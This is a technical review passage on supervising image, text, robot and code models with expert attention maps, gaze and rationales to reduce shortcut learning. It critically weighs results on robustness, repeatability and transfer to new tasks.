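Training used only half of the ImageNet classes, but average accuracy on ObjectNet across four networks rose by 6.5 points for the other half, compared with 6.1 for the classes used in training. This suggests that the networks learned to rely less on background in general. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent, because another comparison reports a different ObjectNet accuracy, 54.3 percent, for what appears to be the same tuned network. A run with shuffled masks would show how much of the gain came from marking the right parts of the images.

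The two experiments differ in their target maps, attribution methods, training images and how freely the network could change its answers. Any of these differences could explain why only one experiment improved accuracy. The target maps are a plausible reason, because Elisha and colleagues marked features that distinguish the classes, while free viewing records whatever viewers happen to look at.

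Knights also tuned a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.3 to 68.7 percent. Knights attributes the difference to architecture, since a transformer has separate attention weights that training can adjust and a convolutional network does not. But the ResNet's maps also moved away from the human ones, with the correlation falling from 0.39 to 0.11. Because the training failed to align the maps, it can't show how successful alignment would affect accuracy. Knights also changed the procedure for the ResNet, using Grad-CAM, updating only the last block of layers and setting λ to 0.01 instead of 1. GradMask, which Viviano and colleagues applied to a smaller ResNet, improved both the map and the accuracy on the heart task, so convolutional networks do not always respond badly.

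### Reading the two changes together

Only testing on shifted data can distinguish a more robust model from one that merely has better maps. *CAMAL* trained the same transformer on photographs of pets with either segmentation masks or rougher maps from CLIP. The transformer's own maps overlapped with the animals by 80.2 percent with the masks and 3.2 percent with the CLIP maps, but its accuracy on ordinary test data was similar, at 85.5 and 85.9 percent respectively. These results don't show how much, if at all, the two models would differ on pets in unfamiliar surroundings.

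The table shows what each combination of results supports, provided that the changes are larger than the variation between runs.

| Map | Accuracy on shifted data | Example | What a developer can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the expert's | Higher | GradMask on enlarged hearts | The training helped against this shift. Controls must show whether the expert's marks were the reason. |
| Closer to the expert's | No higher | Knights's transformer on ObjectNet | The maps look more human. There is no evidence of greater robustness. |
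| No closer | Higher | ActDiff on pneumonia | The model copes better with this shift. The map does not show why. |
| No closer | No higher | RRR on enlarged hearts | The training failed with these marks and settings. Others might still work. |

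## Carrying the correction to other tasks, modalities and architectures

A hospital that has used radiologists' marks to correct its pneumonia classifier may hope to use the classifier on patients from elsewhere, retrain it to find collapsed lungs, or apply the same training method to heart recordings. Researchers call all of these generalisation, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the others will.

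### Three claims and the experiments they need

Robustness to new data means that the corrected model does its original task better than an uncorrected one when the data change. The shifted tests described earlier measure this by comparing models trained with and without the expert's maps.

Transfer to a new task means that the corrected model keeps its advantage after further training on a different task. Testing this takes two stages. Researchers could first train three copies of a network to detect pneumonia, using labels alone, radiologists' marks or shuffled marks. They would then train all three copies to detect collapsed lungs from labels alone, with data in which the corner marker again predicts the diagnosis. Another labels-only copy would receive new marks for the collapsed lungs, to show what a fresh correction can achieve. If $A$ is accuracy on a shifted test of the new task,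 the share of the benefit that carries over is

$$R=\frac{A_{\text{transferred}}-A_{\text{labels}}}{A_{\text{new marks}}-A_{\text{labels}}}.$$

If the labels-only copy scores 60 percent, the copy corrected on pneumonia 64 and the freshly corrected copy 70, then $R$ is 0.4. There is reason to expect a low value, because training on the new task has no alignment loss to stop the network from learning the marker again. A lasting correction could even do harm, since a network that has learned to ignore everything outside the lungs would start at a disadvantage if its next task were to find broken collarbones.

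The method is repeatable if researchers can collect new annotations for another task, data type or architecture, train a new model and get a similar benefit. To test this, they need to fix the training procedure in advance, including the rule for choosing λ, and report every task they tried; otherwise, a method that works on half of all tasks can look universal.

### One recipe on fourteen text tasks

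*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* is a fairly direct test of repeatability. It applied the same attention loss to 14 text tasks and four small language models. The loss was the cross-entropy between the last layer's attention and the rationale, with λ fixed at 1. Based on the counts given earlier, average F1 rose in 27 of the 56 task-model combinations.

Only ten of those 27 gains were consistent when the study resampled its three runs to estimate a 95 percent interval. Five were for BERT, three for Pythia, two for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo. By the same standard, the attention loss made F1 worse in six other combinations. With only three runs, this interval reflects little more than the range of the results.

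The tasks are also less varied than one might expect from their number. They come from six datasets, and eight of the tasks only involve deciding whether a sentence contains a certain kind of name or phrase, with that name or phrase as the rationale. BERT already had an F1 of 0.967 at spotting sentences that mention a person, which left almost no room for improvement. The table shows the percentage change in F1 on the other six tasks.

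| Task | BERT | Pythia | ModernBERT | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding arguments, familiar topics | +1 | −7 | +1 | −1 |
| Finding arguments, new topics | +14 | −7 | −3 | −3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Hate speech, words any annotator marked | +1 | +7 | +22 | +2 |
| Hate speech, words every annotator marked | −1 | +3 | +14 | +2 |

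The argument tasks measure robustness separately from ordinary accuracy by testing whether models can find arguments on topics absent from their training data. On these new topics, rationales raised BERT's F1 from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.82 it reached on familiar topics. The other three models did worse on new topics with rationales than without them. The study's suggestion that explicit guidance helps more when the task is harder may therefore be true of BERT, but it doesn't fit the results for the other models.

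ModernBERT had the largest gain in the table, 22 percent on hate speech, but it started from a poor F1 of 0.50. Training with rationales raised its F1 to 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached from labels alone. Some of this improvement may come from regularisation, which can help a model that trains badly. The study did not include a version trained with random words in place of the rationales, which would have helped to test this.

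The study also tested whether sufficiency could predict which tasks would benefit. Sufficiency here is the drop in the model's confidence in the correct label when only the rationale remains. A value of zero or less means that the model is at least as confident with the rationale alone as with the full input. The hypothesis was that such rationales would help most in training. For BERT, average sufficiency correlated with improvement in the expected direction (−0.49), but with only six datasets the correlation was far from significant ($p = 0.33$). The correlations for the other models were weak or absent.

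For individual texts, the relationship was mostly reversed, with BERT more often right on texts with high sufficiency scores. The study takes this as a sign that the words outside the rationale matter too. But part of the pattern follows from how the score is defined. In a two-class task, a score above 0.5 requires the model to give the correct label a probability above 0.5, so it must have been right, and a score below −0.5 means it was wrong.

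Another proposed influence is how researchers combine the marks of several annotators. On hate speech, marking every word that any annotator highlighted gave larger percentage gains than marking only the words they all highlighted. But the two versions have the same texts and labels, so models trained on labels alone should have scored about the same on both. Instead, ModernBERT trained on labels alone scored 0.50 on the first version and 0.55 on the second. With rationales it reached 0.61 and 0.62, so the first version's larger gain came from its lower baseline. Developers therefore can't use any of these properties to predict whether a new task will benefit.

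### One recipe on four image networks

Whether the alignment loss has any effect can depend on the network. Rezvani Boroujeni, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention Supervision for Defect Localization*, trained four convolutional networks to recognise damaged glass bottles. The 63 images of damaged bottles came with exact masks, which the dataset's creators had drawn for testing other methods. The loss averages the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and pulls the result towards the mask.

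The table shows how well the maps located the damage on images held out from training, averaged over five runs. Each figure is the chance that a damaged pixel scores above an undamaged one.

| Network | Guided map, labels only | Guided map, with masks | Grad-CAM, labels only | Grad-CAM, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.552 | 0.582 | 0.749 | 0.753 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.563 | 0.585 | 0.623 | 0.623 |
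| ResNet50 | 0.464 | 0.550 | 0.543 | 0.579 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.680 | 0.645 | 0.877 | 0.877 |

The guided map improved in three networks but was still not much better than chance. Grad-CAM, which the loss did not target, also improved significantly, but only in ResNet50. Classification did not change significantly in any network.

The correction had little effect on ConvNeXt-T. Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues think the reason is the layer they supervised. In the other networks, the last convolution mixes information from all the channels, so the average of its maps shows where something was found. ConvNeXt-T's last convolution filters each channel separately, so the average is probably almost flat and would give the optimiser little useful signal. They did not test this explanation, but Grad-CAM shows that the network represents where the damage is, so a loss on another layer might work.

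When a method fails on a new architecture, the cause may therefore be the choice of map. This may also explain why, in Knights's comparison of a vision transformer and a ResNet, the ResNet's maps moved away from the human ones. A fair test would confirm that the loss can change each network's maps before comparing the networks' accuracy.

### Players' gaze for agents that imitate

In imitation learning, a model learns to act by copying a person's recorded actions. It can easily learn the wrong cause for those actions. Suppose the recordings come from inside a car where a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The model can predict braking from the light, but when it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes.

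Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (*GABRIL*, 2025) recorded people's gaze during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They discarded recordings in which the person was distracted or performed poorly. Because the participants were skilled at these tasks, their gaze is closer to expert attention than gaze recorded during free viewing.

GABRIL builds a gaze mask for each frame $i$ by adding up blurred spots from the frames around it:

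$$\bar g_i=\sum_{j=-k}^{k}\alpha^{|j|}\,\mathcal N\big((x_{i+j},y_{i+j}),\,\gamma^2\beta^{-2|j|}I\big)$$

where $(x_{i+j},y_{i+j})$ is the gaze position $j$ frames away and $\mathcal N$ is a bell-shaped spot around it. With $\alpha = 0.7$, as in the Atari games, gaze from two frames away counts about half as much as current gaze. A $\beta$ slightly below 1 makes the more distant spots a little wider. The mask includes later frames because people often look at things just before they become important. An alignment loss then pulls the activations of the network's last convolutional layer towards the mask. The finished agent needs no eye tracker.

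Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind ignores misleading cues if the player's gaze does not depend on them and the gaze map determines all of the network's internal features. As they acknowledge, a useful agent cannot meet the second condition, because where a driver looks does not reveal whether the traffic light is red. The case for the method therefore has to come from experiments.

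In one version of the games, the screen also displayed the player's previous action. Repeating that action is often correct in the recordings, but an agent that only repeats its last action plays badly. The table gives the average percentage improvement in game score over plain imitation, with eight trained agents for each game. OREO hides random objects during training and does not use gaze.

| Training | Ordinary games | Previous action displayed |
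|---|---|---|
| GABRIL | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| OREO | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Both | 21.9 | 29.3 |

In the ordinary games, gaze helped no more than randomly hiding objects did. It helped much more when the misleading cue was on the screen, beating plain imitation in 14 of the 15 games. But GABRIL did not remove the damage from the cue, since in 11 games its agents scored lower with the cue displayed than plain imitation scored without it.

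In the driving simulator, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2 percent on routes from the training data and by 8.5 percent on routes with new combinations of weather and lighting. These figures come from one trained model per method, so they could partly reflect a lucky training run.

None of the experiments used gaze from the wrong frames as a control. The displayed action was artificially added to the screen, and almost any mask that favoured the gameplay would have steered the network away from it. Drivers mostly watch the road ahead, so a single average gaze map might also have provided much of the benefit. The best λ was 10 for the games and 0.0001 for driving. These values are not directly comparable because the two tasks have different losses, but a team applying the method to a new setting will probably need to search for λ again.

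GABRIL also has a limit that no spatial mask can overcome. An agent that sees several frames at once can often work out the previous action from how objects have moved, and the objects it needs to watch then carry this misleading cue too.

### Task masks for robots

Large robot models that take camera images and a written instruction usually need further training for each new job, and can then fail when someone leaves an unrelated object on the table. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained a small network to mark the robot's gripper and the objects that matter for an instruction. Annotators made the training masks by clicking on relevant objects in a few frames, and software extended the masks through the rest of the video. The masks are based on judgements about what is relevant to the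 task, not on eye tracking.

During further training, an alignment loss compares these masks with the robot model's attention, averaged over layers, heads and the positions from which the model attends:

$$L_{\text{align}}=\sum_i\left(\frac{\bar a_i}{\sum_k \bar a_k}-\frac{w_i}{\sum_k w_k}\right)^2$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the average attention on image patch $i$ and $w_i$ is the mask's value there. The finished robot runs without the mask network.

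The alignment loss often conflicted with learning the right actions, so Sun and colleagues removed the part of the alignment gradient that opposed the action gradient. For example, if the action gradient is (1, 0) and the alignment gradient is (−1, 2), the method changes the alignment gradient to (0, 2). It changed the gradient in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps. Without this correction, training became unstable.

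The shifted test had three to five unrelated objects with random surfaces scattered across a simulated tabletop. The results table shows the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over eight tasks such as stacking blocks and making coffee.

| Robot model | Usual scene, ordinary training | Usual scene, with masks | Extra objects, ordinary training | Extra objects, with masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
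| SmolVLA | 78 | 82 | 34 | 64 |
| OpenVLA | 61 | 65 | 27 | 50 |
| π0.5 | 83 | 88 | 41 | 71 |
| Motus | 86 | 89 | 53 | 79 |

These are large gains, and all four models improved on all eight tasks when the extra objects were present. The result also held on a real robot arm. Sun and colleagues trained π0.5 on five tasks, including assembling a drawer and folding cloth, then added distractions such as spare furniture parts or a pair of socks. Success with the distractions rose from 27 to 53 percent (from 40 to 80 of 150 attempts). In the usual scenes it rose from 60 to 69 percent.

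The cause of the effect is less certain than its size, because no version used random masks or masks from another task. The abstract mentions experiments on mask quality, but the paper reports no results from them. Sun and colleagues also did not compare their method with a cheaper alternative, pasting random objects into the training videos, which would teach the model to ignore them without any annotation.

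They also measured the change in attention only by the quantity they had trained, the overlap between the model's attention and human masks. In scenes with extra objects, this overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.92. The robot also succeeded more often in those scenes, so the training changed more than the attention maps, but covering individual objects would show more directly what the robot relies on.

The same mask network could supervise four different robot models, so the annotation work did not have to be repeated for each one. However, the network was trained partly on scenes from MimicGen, which also supplied the simulated tasks, so a factory with unfamiliar parts might still need new masks.

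### Image classifiers and agents that click

*Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to still photographs and to an agent that operates a phone. It used object masks for the photographs and boxes around the correct buttons for the phone screens. Both are ordinary annotations that require no special expertise.

Their method avoids gradients when it looks for evidence. It divides an image into 50 regions, finds the region that best supports the model's answer on its own, then adds the region that helps most in combination with the first, and so on. Let $F(S)$ be the support that a set of regions $S$ gives the answer, and let $S_r$ contain the top $r$ regions. The alignment loss for one image is

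$$L_{\text{align}}=\lambda_1 o_1F(S_1)+\lambda_2\sum_{r=2}^{k}o_r\max\big(F(S_r)-F(S_{r-1})-\gamma,\,0\big)$$

where $o_r$ is 1 if region $r$ lies mostly outside the annotated area and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small allowance.

Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "dog", and its strongest region is a patch of grass with a support of 0.6. Adding the dog's head raises the support to 0.8, and then adding a piece of fence raises it to 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.05$ and both weights at 0.5, the grass adds 0.3 to the loss, the head adds nothing and the fence adds 0.025. The penalty falls mainly on strong evidence in the wrong place, so a network can still use background that contributes little. Chen and colleagues apply the penalty only to images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence.

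On a set of photographs with object masks, accuracy rose from 51.5 to 56.9 percent for a vision transformer, from 60.8 to 65.5 for CLIP and from 55.0 to 55.9 for a ResNet. On a set taken from ImageNet, the same models gained 5.0, 0.1 and 1.7 points. Searching for regions slows training. One pass through the data took CLIP 43 seconds with ordinary training and almost eight minutes with the alignment loss.

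The test images were mostly like the training images. The one exception was a test that added random noise to the photographs, which raised the ResNet's advantage from 0.9 to 4.1 points but reduced CLIP's from 4.7 to 1.6. Adding noise checks whether a network can handle poor images, but it leaves objects against their usual backgrounds, so the result is only weak evidence about shortcuts.

For the phone agent, the share of clicks on the correct button rose from 84.6 to 89.2 percent. This would fit an increase from 55 to 58 correct clicks on 65 test screens. Chen and colleagues did not test the agent on redesigned screens or unfamiliar apps, where relying on a button's usual position would matter. As with the robots, there was no comparison version trained with random regions. The researchers also judged the maps with the same attribution methods that guided the training.

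### Programmers' gaze in code models

The method can also be tested on another kind of data, programmers' eye movements. Two studies, both with a first author named Zhang, use the same recordings of 27 programmers reading and summarising Java code.

*EyeLayer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small module on 625 of these recordings, which cover 64 pieces of code. The module predicts where programmers would look, as a combination of three bell-shaped curves along the code, and adjusts a language model's internal vectors accordingly. The model then writes a one-sentence summary of the code. Summaries were scored with BLEU-4, which measures overlap with a human-written summary. On 1,095 test examples, scores rose by 1.0 to 2.0 points in all five models, from starting scores of 13 to 16.

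The comparison models had neither the gaze data nor the module, so either could explain the gains. Another experiment suggests that the module's design matters a lot. One Llama model's score rose from 14.3 to 16.2 with three curves, but only to 14.6 with one curve and the same gaze data. Training the three-curve module on shuffled gaze, or without gaze, would show what the recordings add.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *EyeMulator*, changed only the training loss. They counted how often programmers looked at each type of code element and gave the elements that attracted more looks a higher weight:

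$$w_j=w_{\text{base}}+\frac{1}{\log(f_j+2)}+q_{s_j}$$

where $f_j$ is how common the token is and $q_{s_j}$ is the estimated chance that a programmer looks at an element of its type. For loops, $q$ is 0.62. A mistake on a loop therefore costs the model more than a mistake on an equally common element that programmers tend to skip. A further loss term rewards the model for predicting the elements on simulated gaze paths.

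The gaze data came from people summarising code, but the models also learned to complete code and to translate it from Java to C#, which tests whether annotations from one task can help with others. Scores rose in all 36 combinations of six models, three tasks and two amounts of training data. However, the researchers selected the published runs from several versions, which makes gains in every combination less surprising.

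In one control, random weights produced much of the gain. A Llama model's accuracy at code completion was 81.9 percent with ordinary training, 84.4 percent with random weights and 85.1 percent with gaze. Random weights did much worse than gaze in four other comparisons, all on translation or summarisation, but the gaze scores there differ from those in the main results, possibly because the experiments used different settings. Four models' accuracy at code completion rose from between 74 and 82 percent to above 99 percent. None of the four had a control on this task, and the change is too large to credit to gaze without one.

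EyeMulator changed what the models learned to predict more than where they attended. In the Llama model, the concentration of attention during code completion barely changed, from 0.80347 to 0.80345. The method may still be useful, but it is closer to reweighting prediction errors than to aligning attention.

Code is a form of text, so moving to it is a smaller step than moving to sound or physiological signals. In a heart recording, an expert would mark stretches of time instead of words or patches, and the alignment loss would compare those marks with the model's attention over time. Shuffled maps would need some care as controls because heartbeats repeat. Marks from another patient could land on the right part of a beat by chance, so the shuffled map might still contain much of the expert's knowledge.

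### Which claim has the least support

The table sorts these experiments by the claim they test. Some of them bear on more than one.

| Claim | Evidence in favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new data | Robots among extra objects, Atari agents shown the previous action, BERT on new topics | No random or shuffled maps |
| Repeatability of the method | Gains from gaze, masks or rationales in games, robots, photographs, phone screens and code | Results vary with the task and network, and settings often need a new search |
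| Transfer to a new task | Indirect evidence from two gaze-trained vision-language models | No direct comparison after training on another task from labels alone |

Transfer to a new task has the least support. The robot masks and programmers' gaze show that annotations can be reused, but in both cases the researchers reapplied the correction for each new model or task. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* likewise trained a separate model with rationales for every task.

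The Gaze-Guided Reasoner comes closer to testing whether a correction survives retraining, because its later training used other problems and no gaze data. After that training, the model still matched human fixations better, but its small gain in accuracy had disappeared. GazeX's radiology tasks had no matching model trained without gaze for comparison. A developer who retrains a corrected model for another purpose should therefore assume the correction is lost until a test on shifted data from the new task shows otherwise.
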